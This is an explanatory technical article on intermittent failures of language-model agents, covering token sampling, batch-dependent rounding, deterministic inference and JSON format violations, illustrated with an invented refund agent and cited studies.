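# Semantic Heisenbugs: intermittent failures of language models in agents, and how to test for them

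## Intermittent failures in software and in language-model agents

A semantic Heisenbug is a failure in what a language model's output says or does that appears on only some runs of a task, even though the tester has held the conditions fixed. The phrase adapts "Heisenbug", an old programmers' joke for a bug that vanishes when someone studies it. Such failures matter most in agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. An agent may finish a task on one run, then on the next break the format that the surrounding software expects, misread a tool's definition, or repeat itself endlessly.

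For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three models working as agents on ten office-like tasks. In one task, Q502, the agent had to answer six questions about a database of companies, products, customers and orders, and write the answers to a file. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, succeeded in 13 of 30 runs.

The 17 failures had little in common. Most often Maverick wrote an essentially correct query but guessed the values to filter on instead of looking up which values the column held. Sometimes it found that a company in the question was missing from the database and used a similar company's figures. In one run it misinterpreted the database's schema (the description of its tables and columns) and calculated the "average order amount" from quantity times base price, although the orders table had a column for the amount. In another it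 completed five of the six queries, then produced fragments such as "Returns:" more than a thousand times and never wrote the file. The fragments resemble the tool descriptions in the agent's prompt, where every tool has a line that begins "Returns:".

Roig ran all models at a temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, and Roig picked a fairly low value to reduce randomness while leaving the models room to try another approach after an error. Each run could last at most 20 rounds, with one tool and about 8,000 tokens of output per round. The benchmark fills in new names and thresholds and builds a new database for each run, so the 13 successes in 30 runs reflect differences between the questions as well as variation in the model's behavior on any one question.

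Models failed at other tasks in the same study at very different rates. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, correctly created a directory and two files in 29 of 30 runs. In the remaining run it left out a closing curly brace, received an error message, and failed to fix the mistake in 19 more attempts. On a task with four spreadsheet files, Maverick succeeded in only 2 of 30 runs, and 14 of the 28 failures ended in runaway repetition for which Roig found no clear trigger.

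### How an agent runs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In a model call, a program sends the model some text and receives a continuation. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the server picks one, usually with some randomness. This repeats until the output is complete. The model's context is the text it can take into account at a given moment.

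A model call by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers write a harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds prompts, parses outputs, calls tools and decides when to stop. The harness tells the model which tools exist by means of a tool schema, a machine-readable definition of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. An invented example will make this concrete. A shop has an agent that handles complaints, and the agent has a single tool:

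```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund part or all of an order.",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "description": "in cents"},
    "reason": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
  }
}
```

A customer writes that one of the two mugs in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund for that mug. The harness builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, the tool schema, the customer's message and the order record, which lists two mugs at $12 each. The model returns a call to `issue_refund` with the order number, the amount 1200 and the reason "damaged". The harness parses the call, passes it to the payment system, adds the result ("refund accepted") to the context and calls the model again. The model writes a short reply to the customer and requests no tool, which the harness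 treats as the end of the task.

This cycle of model call, tool call and tool result is the agent loop. One complete attempt at the task is a run, and the record of everything that passed between model, harness and tools is its trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls much the same thing a trajectory and argues that many agent failures are visible only there. The refund agent needs two model calls, but agents that fix reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and a misunderstanding in the first step may not show until the last.

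Even the refund agent can fail in all the ways that concern a tester of intermittent failures. If the model omits the closing brace of its call, the harness cannot parse it, which is a format violation. If the model misreads the schema and gives the amount as 12, the call parses and 12 is a valid integer, but the customer receives twelve cents. In a text loop, the model repeats the same apology within one output until it reaches the length limit. In an action loop, the model keeps requesting the refund after the payment system has accepted it, which could be expensive.

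### Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and Heisenbugs

Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, conjectured in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) that most faults left in mature software are "soft", meaning that the operation usually works if the program resets its state and retries. Testing has by then removed the hard bugs, which fail on every retry. The remaining bugs tend to depend on rare circumstances, such as a full disk or a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two concurrent activities finishes first. Gray called the hard kind Bohrbugs, because they are solid like Bohr's model of the atom, and the soft kind Heisenbugs, bringing two names that programmers already used into the literature on reliability.

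Gray tested the idea on several dozen systems, using the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues print jobs. The spooler ran as cooperating processes. When one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the work. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, which happened for only one of 132 faults. Gray also cites a less extreme result from a study of IBM's MVS operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

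The word Heisenbug had appeared in print before Gray used it, in the 1983 proceedings of a symposium on debugging, and the database researcher Bruce Lindsay later recalled being present when colleagues first defined it. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*, he defines it more narrowly than Gray's retry test does, as a problem that goes away when someone turns on tracing or changes a parameter to find out why the system is misbehaving. Gray also knew this sense and wrote that a bug-catcher may disturb the situation just enough to make the bug disappear. The two senses often coincide in concurrent programs, where an added print statement changes the timing and therefore the outcome of a race, but they need not coincide elsewhere.

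*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) defines a Bohrbug as an anomaly that recurs under a well-defined set of conditions, even if nobody yet understands those conditions. A Mandelbug, named after the Mandelbrot set, has causes so complex and obscure that it appears non-deterministic. Heisenbugs are Mandelbugs that disappear or change when someone investigates them. The non-determinism may be only apparent. *Fighting Bugs* (Grottke and Trivedi, 2007) explains why software may behave differently under *apparently* identical conditions. One reason is that a long delay can separate the moment a fault takes effect from the visible failure, so an engineer who repeats only the last few steps misses the earlier ones that led to it.

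In the best-known count of these types, *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) classified faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA/Jet Propulsion Laboratory missions. Weiss and colleagues report that, of the 520 faults, 61.4% were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, Chillarege (2011) put the share of Mandelbugs in another set of software at roughly 20 to 40%, and complained that the existing definitions leave people confused about the types.

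These shares are far from Gray's 131 in 132. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Gray looked at faults that occurred in a mature program in daily use, after testing, and classified them by the outcome of a retry. The space study sorted the faults found in the on-board software by type. Neither set of numbers is evidence of how language-model failures divide.

Software testers call a test flaky when it passes on one run and fails on another although nobody has changed the code. Huo and colleagues compare agents' intermittent failures to flaky tests, and point out that in practice a developer who sees one failed run may be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky random draw or a temporary problem in the environment.

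### A working definition

The old terms classify a bug as one kind of thing or another. For agents it is more useful to ask how often a failure happens. Let *C* stand for the conditions that the tester holds fixed, and *F* for one stated way of failing, such as "the refund is not 1200 cents". The failure rate is

*p* = P(*F* occurs in a run | *C*),

and the failure is a semantic Heisenbug under *C* if 0 < *p* < 1. At *p* = 1 the agent fails every time and the tester has the equivalent of a Bohrbug. One failure and one success under the same *C* are enough to show that *p* lies in between. An unbroken row of successes proves much less, since a failure with a rate of 1% will usually stay hidden through 30 runs.

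Taken literally, the definition covers almost every conceivable failure. When the server samples tokens from the model's full probability distribution, almost any output has a nonzero chance of appearing, even if it is only one in a billion. A failure's rate is therefore more informative than the label, because a wrong refund is an urgent problem for the shop if it happens once in thirty runs but not if it happens once in a billion.

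The rate is also meaningless unless the tester specifies what *C* contains. tianpan.co's *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token* (2026) lists what a developer must log to reconstruct a model call, and most of the table below follows that list.

| Part of *C* | What the tester has to pin down | What could change for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact final text, after the harness has filled in every variable | A new template moves the order record below the complaint |
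| Context | All earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool outputs | An old complaint from the same customer enters the context |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, limits on unlikely tokens, maximum length, any format constraint | Someone raises the temperature from 0 to 0.7 |
| Model version | The dated snapshot, since a product name can cover several | The provider updates the model under the same name |
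| Server load | Which other requests the server handles at the same moment | The same request runs at noon and at midnight |
| Tool results | What each tool returns, including errors and delays | The payment system times out on one run |

A tester who rents a model from a provider cannot control the server load. *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) also warns chatbot users that the same input may give different outputs even at temperature zero. The probability *p* reflects the variation in everything the tester does not fix. If the tester could fix everything, including the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic, every run would give the same output and *p* would be exactly 0 or 1. Whether a failure counts as a semantic Heisenbug therefore depends partly on how much the tester can control.

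Maverick's 13 successes in 30 don't establish whether it fails intermittently on any one input, because the inputs varied too. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) explains that the benchmark creates 30 versions of each question with independent random values, and that the difficulty can change drastically between versions. If *p*(*x*) is the failure rate on version *x*, the expected share of failures is the average of *p*(*x*) over the versions. An average of 17/30 could mean that Maverick fails every version a little more than half the time, or that it always fails 17 versions and always passes the other 13. In the second case, the task contains no semantic Heisenbug, only Bohrbugs that certain inputs trigger.

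The traces make the second possibility plausible. A random version may ask about a company that isn't in the database, in which case the right answer is 0. A model that always substituted a similar company would reliably fail on exactly those versions. At a temperature of 0.4, some real variation between runs is very likely, but measuring it would require running one frozen version repeatedly.

Changing the prompt can greatly change how often a model fails. Another model in the study, DeepSeek V3.1, averaged 52.9% success on Q502 over eight batches of 30 runs, with single batches ranging from 12 to 20 successes. Success rose to 87.5% in a variant of the task that added a hint to inspect the schema first and answer 0 if the company was missing. On a simpler database question, instructing Granite 4 Small to begin with the schema tool raised its successes from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30. A failure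 rate therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and is incomplete if reported without them.

### How well the name fits

Intermittent model failures are Heisenbugs by Gray's retry test, because a second attempt often succeeds. But the test is unreliable for them. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, a retry also fails with probability *p*, so a single retry would misclassify a failure that occurs in 57% of runs as a Bohrbug more often than not. One retry classified Gray's spooler faults well enough because they were rare events in a program that nearly always worked.

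Most of these failures are not Heisenbugs by Lindsay's definition. Saving the trace of a refund run does not change the probabilities of the model's tokens, so observation alone does not make the failure less likely. But the failure can disappear if a developer changes *C* while investigating, for example by setting the temperature to zero to get a stable result, adding "explain your reasoning" to the prompt, or replaying the request late at night on a lightly loaded server. Those cases resemble the classic Heisenbug, and they are common enough in debugging to partly justify the name.

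Mandelbug is the better label in the older classification, though it also fits loosely. The term describes behaviour that only seems random because its causes are too complex to follow. A language model's behaviour is partly random by design, because the server samples tokens at random. There may also be no faulty line of code to find.

The word "semantic" adds that last point. When the refund agent pays out twelve cents, every program has worked as written: the server has sampled correctly, the harness has parsed correctly and the payment system has carried out a valid request. The error is in the content of the request. Even when the model leaves out a brace, the parser is right to reject the call, and the mistake is in the model's text. A crash in the payment system would be an ordinary software fault, unrelated to the model.

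"Semantic Heisenbug" is not a standard term and has no known originator. Researchers who study the same failures mostly write about non-determinism or use terms from work on flaky tests.

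## Why the same request gives different outputs

Identical requests to a language model can give different outputs because the server usually picks each token at random, and because the probabilities it picks from shift slightly with the server's load. In an agent, changes in tools and data add further variation.

### How the server picks a token

Suppose the refund agent's harness expects a JSON object, which has to begin with an opening brace. Before each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, the probability at temperature *T* is

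*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

In an invented example, the brace has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1 and the chatty opening "Sure" has 0.02. The brace is then 49 times as likely as "Sure", so their logits differ by ln 49, or about 3.9. At temperature *T*, the ratio becomes 49^(1/*T*), and the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + 49^(1/*T*)).

| Temperature | Brace compared with "Sure" | Chance of "Sure" in one call | Chance of at least one "Sure" in 40 calls |
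|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,401 times as likely | 0.04% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 49 times as likely | 2% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 13 times as likely | 7% | 94% |

The last column assumes that the agent faces the same choice in 40 independent model calls. Real calls differ, but the column shows roughly how a small risk per call adds up over many calls.

The server chooses a token by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, drawing a random number in that range and taking the token whose interval contains the number. At temperature 1, any number below 0.98 gives the brace. The server then adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes the logits for the next token from this longer context. If the chosen token was "Sure", a friendly sentence is now much more likely to follow than a JSON object.

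Many servers discard unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p sampling, the server keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95, the brace alone meets the threshold, so "Sure" can't occur. At temperature 1.5, the brace has only 93%, so "Sure" stays in the draw with its 7%. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical top-p values, and either would keep "Sure" in the draw even at temperature 1.

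Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. A temperature of zero normally means greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In the example, greedy decoding removes the failure. But if "Sure" had a probability of 0.51 and the brace 0.49, greedy decoding would produce the failure every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the choice more consistent but not necessarily better, and it can make a model more likely to repeat itself.

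### How one token changes a whole run

In a chatbot, a different token often means only a different phrasing. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain why it matters more in an agent. They write round *r* of the agent loop as

*S*ᵣ → *Y*ᵣ → *A*ᵣ → *O*ᵣ → *S*ᵣ₊₁.

The agent's state *S*ᵣ consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model receives a prompt built from this state and generates the output *Y*ᵣ. The harness parses the output into an action *A*ᵣ, a tool or the environment returns an observation *O*ᵣ, and all of this goes into the next state.

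On a good run of the refund agent, *Y*₁ is a call to `issue_refund`, *A*₁ is the refund, *O*₁ is "refund accepted" and *S*₂ contains a completed refund. If the first token is "Sure", *Y*₁ may instead be a friendly promise to refund the mug, with no tool call. A harness that treats such a message as the end of the task will send it to the customer and stop without issuing a refund. A stricter harness will reject the output and call the model again, but *S*₂ will then contain a failed attempt and an error message, which stay in the context for all of the model's later outputs.

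The token can look correct. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent writes a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on another. Both queries are valid, but they return different customers.

Random token choice is only one of the layers where Hydari and Iqbal say variation can arise. The table applies these layers to the refund agent.

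| Layer | What varies | Example | Can a fixed seed prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw | "Sure" replaces the brace | Yes, if the probabilities stay the same |
| Model computation and serving | The probabilities | Other users' requests change the arithmetic | No |
| State and context | The text that the model receives | The harness retrieves an older refund policy | No |
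| Parsing and orchestration | How the harness handles the output | A slow reply triggers a retry | No |
| Tools and environment | What the tools return | A colleague has already refunded the order | No |
| Business outcome | The combined effect of the other layers | The customer gets $12, an apology or nothing | No |

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents try to fix the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each combination of model, harness and temperature. In the 60,000 traces, two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies for solving the problem.

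### What a seed fixes

The server's random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Reusing the seed reproduces the sequence, so random sampling can be repeatable.

Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model produce the same output if they have the same weights, context, decoding code and random number generator state, and if their arithmetic is identical. Both copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number, so they choose the same token. Their contexts and generator states still match afterwards, so the argument applies again to the next token. The tutorial includes code to try this with two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, on an ordinary processor.

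The argument fails if the probabilities differ even slightly between runs. If the brace's probability falls from 0.980 to 0.979, a draw of 0.9795 selects the brace in the first run and "Sure" in the second, even though the seed is the same. Most draws are too far from a boundary to be affected, but one changed token is enough to make the outputs diverge, because every later token is then generated from a different context.

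Companies that rent out models therefore promise little reproducibility. OpenAI's documentation describes its seed parameter as a "best effort" and does not guarantee determinism. Each response includes a fingerprint of the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly" be identical. Microsoft's documentation for the same feature adds that some variability is "not uncommon" even then. The feature may also be discontinued. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that the older Chat Completions interface marks the parameter as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface lacks it.

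### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so setting a seed has no effect. It would always produce the same output if the model computed exactly the same logits each time, but in practice rounding makes the logits vary slightly.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

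Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many additions in parallel. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add in a consistent order as long as their inputs have the same shape. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues against the popular explanation that the order changes during text generation because the GPU combines additions in whatever order they finish.

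The shape changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batching is much more efficient than processing requests one at a time. With a large batch, each core of the chip can compute complete sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the logits.

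Most serving software therefore lacks batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests the server processes with it. An operator who replayed all of the server's traffic would get the same outputs, but the outputs are unpredictable to an individual user, who neither sees nor controls the other requests.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split: 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but later ones produced dozens more versions.

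The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. For example, the attention kernel, which combines information from earlier tokens, normally divides those tokens into however many equal parts will keep the chip busy. The new version always divides them into blocks of 256, with any remainder in a shorter last block.

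Determinism made the server slower. On a single GPU with a smaller model, ordinary software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Developers of the two main open-source serving programs have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on the same kernels, and vLLM's documentation lists batch invariance as a feature on many Nvidia GPUs.

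Two later papers found that batch-invariant kernels were still slow, and avoided most of the slowdown by keeping the batch shape constant so that ordinary kernels would add numbers in a consistent order. In *BlockLock* (2026), batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the response time, while a fixed batch shape added only 5.4 to 6.9%. In *CoRun* (2026), latency rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels, and to 32.6 with the paper's own scheduling method. A tester who runs an open model can thus remove this source of variation with a moderate slowdown.

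### Near-ties and numerical precision

A tiny change in the logits can change the output of greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Few steps have such a near-tie, but a whole answer often contains at least one. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) ran five open models in batches and compared their outputs with a deterministic reference, counting steps up to the first difference in each answer. The chosen tokens differed at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If every step carried that 0.48% risk independently, about 62% of 200-token answers would contain at least one difference.

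Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the ties have to be. They ran fixed texts through a very small Qwen model in 16-bit precision (float16), running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the gap between the top two logits had been below 0.05, so the most likely token was at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all positions had such a small gap. As a control, they ran each text alone twice and found no changes, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's claim that batching is responsible, rather than random timing on the chip.

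The threshold of 0.05 applies only to float16. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the range of possible values and fewer for precision. It stores 7 bits of a number's digits, compared with 10 in float16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest shifts in the gap were 8 times as large in BF16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from the differences of 3 and 13 bits. On one GPU, the token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, at 45 in float16 and at none in FP32.

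In an earlier study, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects complete answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the MATH500 benchmark, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's answers diverged between configurations on over 90% of the questions in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two logits had differed by only about 0.125 in the first configuration, and rounding was enough to close the gap.

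Reasoning models vary most because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an early change in one token can alter much of the text that follows. The same DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. The contest has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. The configurations also differed in hardware, and a user whose requests always go to the same kind of machine would probably see less variation. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues reduce the extra memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation.

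Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) recorded token probabilities over 50 runs per configuration, with other prompts in the same batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, so the difference comes from softmax. At temperature 1, a small change *δ* in a token's logit changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A logit change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.98 by only about 0.2.

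Sampling and rounding therefore tend to cause different failures. In the example of the brace and "Sure", the logits are 3.9 apart, many times the largest shifts in these experiments, so rounding would practically never produce "Sure" at temperature zero. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce it once in 50 calls. But if a customer complains that a mug arrived cracked and in the wrong colour, the reasons "damaged" and "wrong_item" might be almost tied, and rounding could make the refund agent alternate between them even under greedy decoding.

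The studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues saw more in small batches, Fu and colleagues saw more in large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The three set-ups differed in too many ways to settle the question. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. In BF16, their model's results did not depend on the batch for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens a batch of 8 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions. A tester who tried only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

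Because the risk lies in near-ties, remedies that target them can use less computation. Chu and colleagues run the server normally and recompute a token with deterministic arithmetic only when the top two logits are close. For two ordinary models, this made every tested answer reproducible while rechecking 15 to 19% of tokens, but a reasoning model needed about half its tokens rechecked. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to avoid near-ties by penalising small gaps between the top two logits. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 2.9 points, and the remaining switches happened at gaps as wide as before.

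In agents, rounding can cause as much variation as deliberate randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread of scores between runs was never smaller at temperature zero than at the model developers' recommended settings, as they had expected it to be, and was sometimes larger. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8 and 25.2% of the problems over ten runs at temperature zero. Some of this variation may come from the agents' environment, such as the timing of tools. The early divergence of the traces suggests another reason, which is that two long runs continue to diverge after their first different token, largely regardless of whether a random draw or a rounding error caused the difference.

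### When investigation changes the failure

Some ordinary debugging steps change a model's probabilities. The most common is rerunning a failed request on its own. The original request ran on a busy server in a batch with other requests, but on a developer's idle test machine it runs in a batch of one. Chu and colleagues point out that the same request can produce different tokens alone than in a larger batch, even at temperature zero.

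A request that runs alone under greedy decoding, on the same hardware and software, gives the same output every time. If that output is correct, the developer can repeat the test a hundred times without seeing the failure, and may wrongly conclude that the bug report was mistaken. This is a Heisenbug even in Bruce Lindsay's narrow sense. To reproduce the failure, the developer would have to recreate the batch as well as the request, which a customer of a commercial provider cannot do.

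In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave poor responses. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults, one of which was in the code that selects tokens. Its servers with Google's TPU chips used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The approximation was supposed to affect only very unlikely candidates, but a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

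In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that their servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. The compiler bug was hard to diagnose because its behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reverted the change there too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

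Inside Anthropic, this was a traditional Heisenbug in ordinary software. A customer testing an agent would have seen only that the model sometimes wrote something strange, which fits the working definition of a semantic Heisenbug. Failures in a model's text therefore do not prove that the model is at fault.

In another of the three faults, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. Retries were therefore not independent attempts, and a fault that most customers never noticed could look permanent to an affected user.

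### Whether outputs should be deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab regards unintended variation as a bug that engineers should fix, and criticises the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in an already probabilistic system. According to vLLM's documentation, batch invariance makes the serving software and the model easier to debug, and lets larger systems test against consistent behaviour. If a regression test passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, determinism lets the developer rule out rounding and look for a real change.

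In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against determinism as a general goal. In their view, a language model represents a distribution of possible outputs, and a single fixed output hides most of what the model can do, both good and bad. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that outputs vary but keep appearing at the same rates. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the result of the task stays the same even if the wording changes. They want developers to aim for the last two and to keep bitwise determinism for special purposes such as debugging and regression tests, where they call it indispensable.

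Their argument about rare failures is convincing. Repeating a test of the refund agent under greedy decoding would never reveal the "Sure" failure, even though the agent would fail in one call in 50 at temperature 1. Temperature can also change average performance, so tests at temperature zero can be misleading about an agent deployed at temperature 1. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero.

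Joshi and colleagues offer weaker evidence against deterministic inference. They gave 17 models reworded versions of standard language tasks and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Claude, for example, kept 85 to 91% with random sampling and 79 to 82% with greedy decoding. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the greedy result was a single answer. Voting often improves accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that determinism caused the difference.

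They also treat greedy decoding and deterministic computation as nearly the same thing, but a tester can have either without the other. With batch-invariant kernels and a fixed seed, a server can sample at temperature 1 and still reproduce any run exactly. A tester could then run the refund agent with 1,000 different seeds to see how often it writes "Sure", and a developer could use the seed of any failed run to replay the model's part of it. Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend seeded or deterministic runs for diagnosis and repeated runs to measure how an agent behaves in production.

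Deterministic serving also helps customers less than it helps testers. If "damaged" and "wrong_item" are almost equally likely for a complaint, a deterministic server will give that exact complaint the same reason every time, but another customer who describes the same mug in slightly different words may still get the other reason.

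## Output that breaks the required format

A format violation occurs when the harness cannot parse a model's output into the required structure. Most harnesses check the output in two stages: a parser turns the text into a data object, and a validator then compares the object with the schema, checking, for example, that an amount is an integer and that no required field is missing. Most benchmarks count an output as valid only if it passes both stages. A call that passes both can still contain the wrong amount, which is a separate kind of failure.

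The table shows common violations for the refund agent, whose harness expects a JSON object with an order number, a reason and an amount.

| Form | Specimen | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prose around the JSON | `Sure, here is the refund: {"order_id": "4417", ...}` | A strict parser expects the object to come first |
| Code fence | The correct object between two lines of backticks | Backticks are not part of JSON |
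| Missing bracket or quote | `{"order_id": "4417, "reason": "damaged", ...}` | The order number has no closing quotation mark |
| Trailing comma | `{..., "amount": 1200,}` | JavaScript allows the last comma, but JSON does not |
| Output cut off at the length limit | `{"order_id": "4417", "reason": "damaged", "amount": 12` | The object never closes |
| Tool call written as ordinary text | `I will now call issue_refund for order 4417.` | The reply has no call in the place where the harness looks for one |
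| Empty reply | Nothing | There is nothing to parse |

The last two forms are easy to miss because a harness that treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the task will record a finished run instead of an error.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 35 PDF documents to JSON. Of the 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid output: 41 replies were empty, 31 had trailing commas and 9 broke off early. In the other 22 attempts, the provider rejected the document as too long, so the model never wrote anything. The type of error depended heavily on the model. All the trailing commas came from Claude and Gemini models, and all but five of the empty replies came from GPT models. Tests designed around one model's typical mistakes may therefore miss another's.

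Truncation can be a symptom of another failure. In *templar* (2026), a system that builds templates for radiology reports, some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. One output contained the same 130-character value 1,714 times.

Developers also report such problems as bugs. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,268 posts and code snippets about faulty agents, and labelled cases "parsing bugs" when the model's output did not match what the parser or the user expected. These made up 3.6% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 0.5% on GitHub. The difference probably arises because parsing bugs tend to appear while someone is first building an agent, whereas GitHub mostly contains systems that already work. These percentages don't measure how often runs fail, since a developer whose harness quietly recovers from bad JSON has no reason to report a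 bug.

### How small risks add up

Suppose every token has the same small probability *q* of breaking the format, independently of the others. An output of *n* tokens then contains at least one break with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the per-token risk *q* is 0.01%, about 5% of 500-token outputs break the format. The same formula works for whole calls. If each call has a 1% risk, about 18% of 20-call runs contain at least one violation. An agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 20 calls produces 10,000 tokens, so a per-token risk of 0.01% would affect about 63% of its runs.

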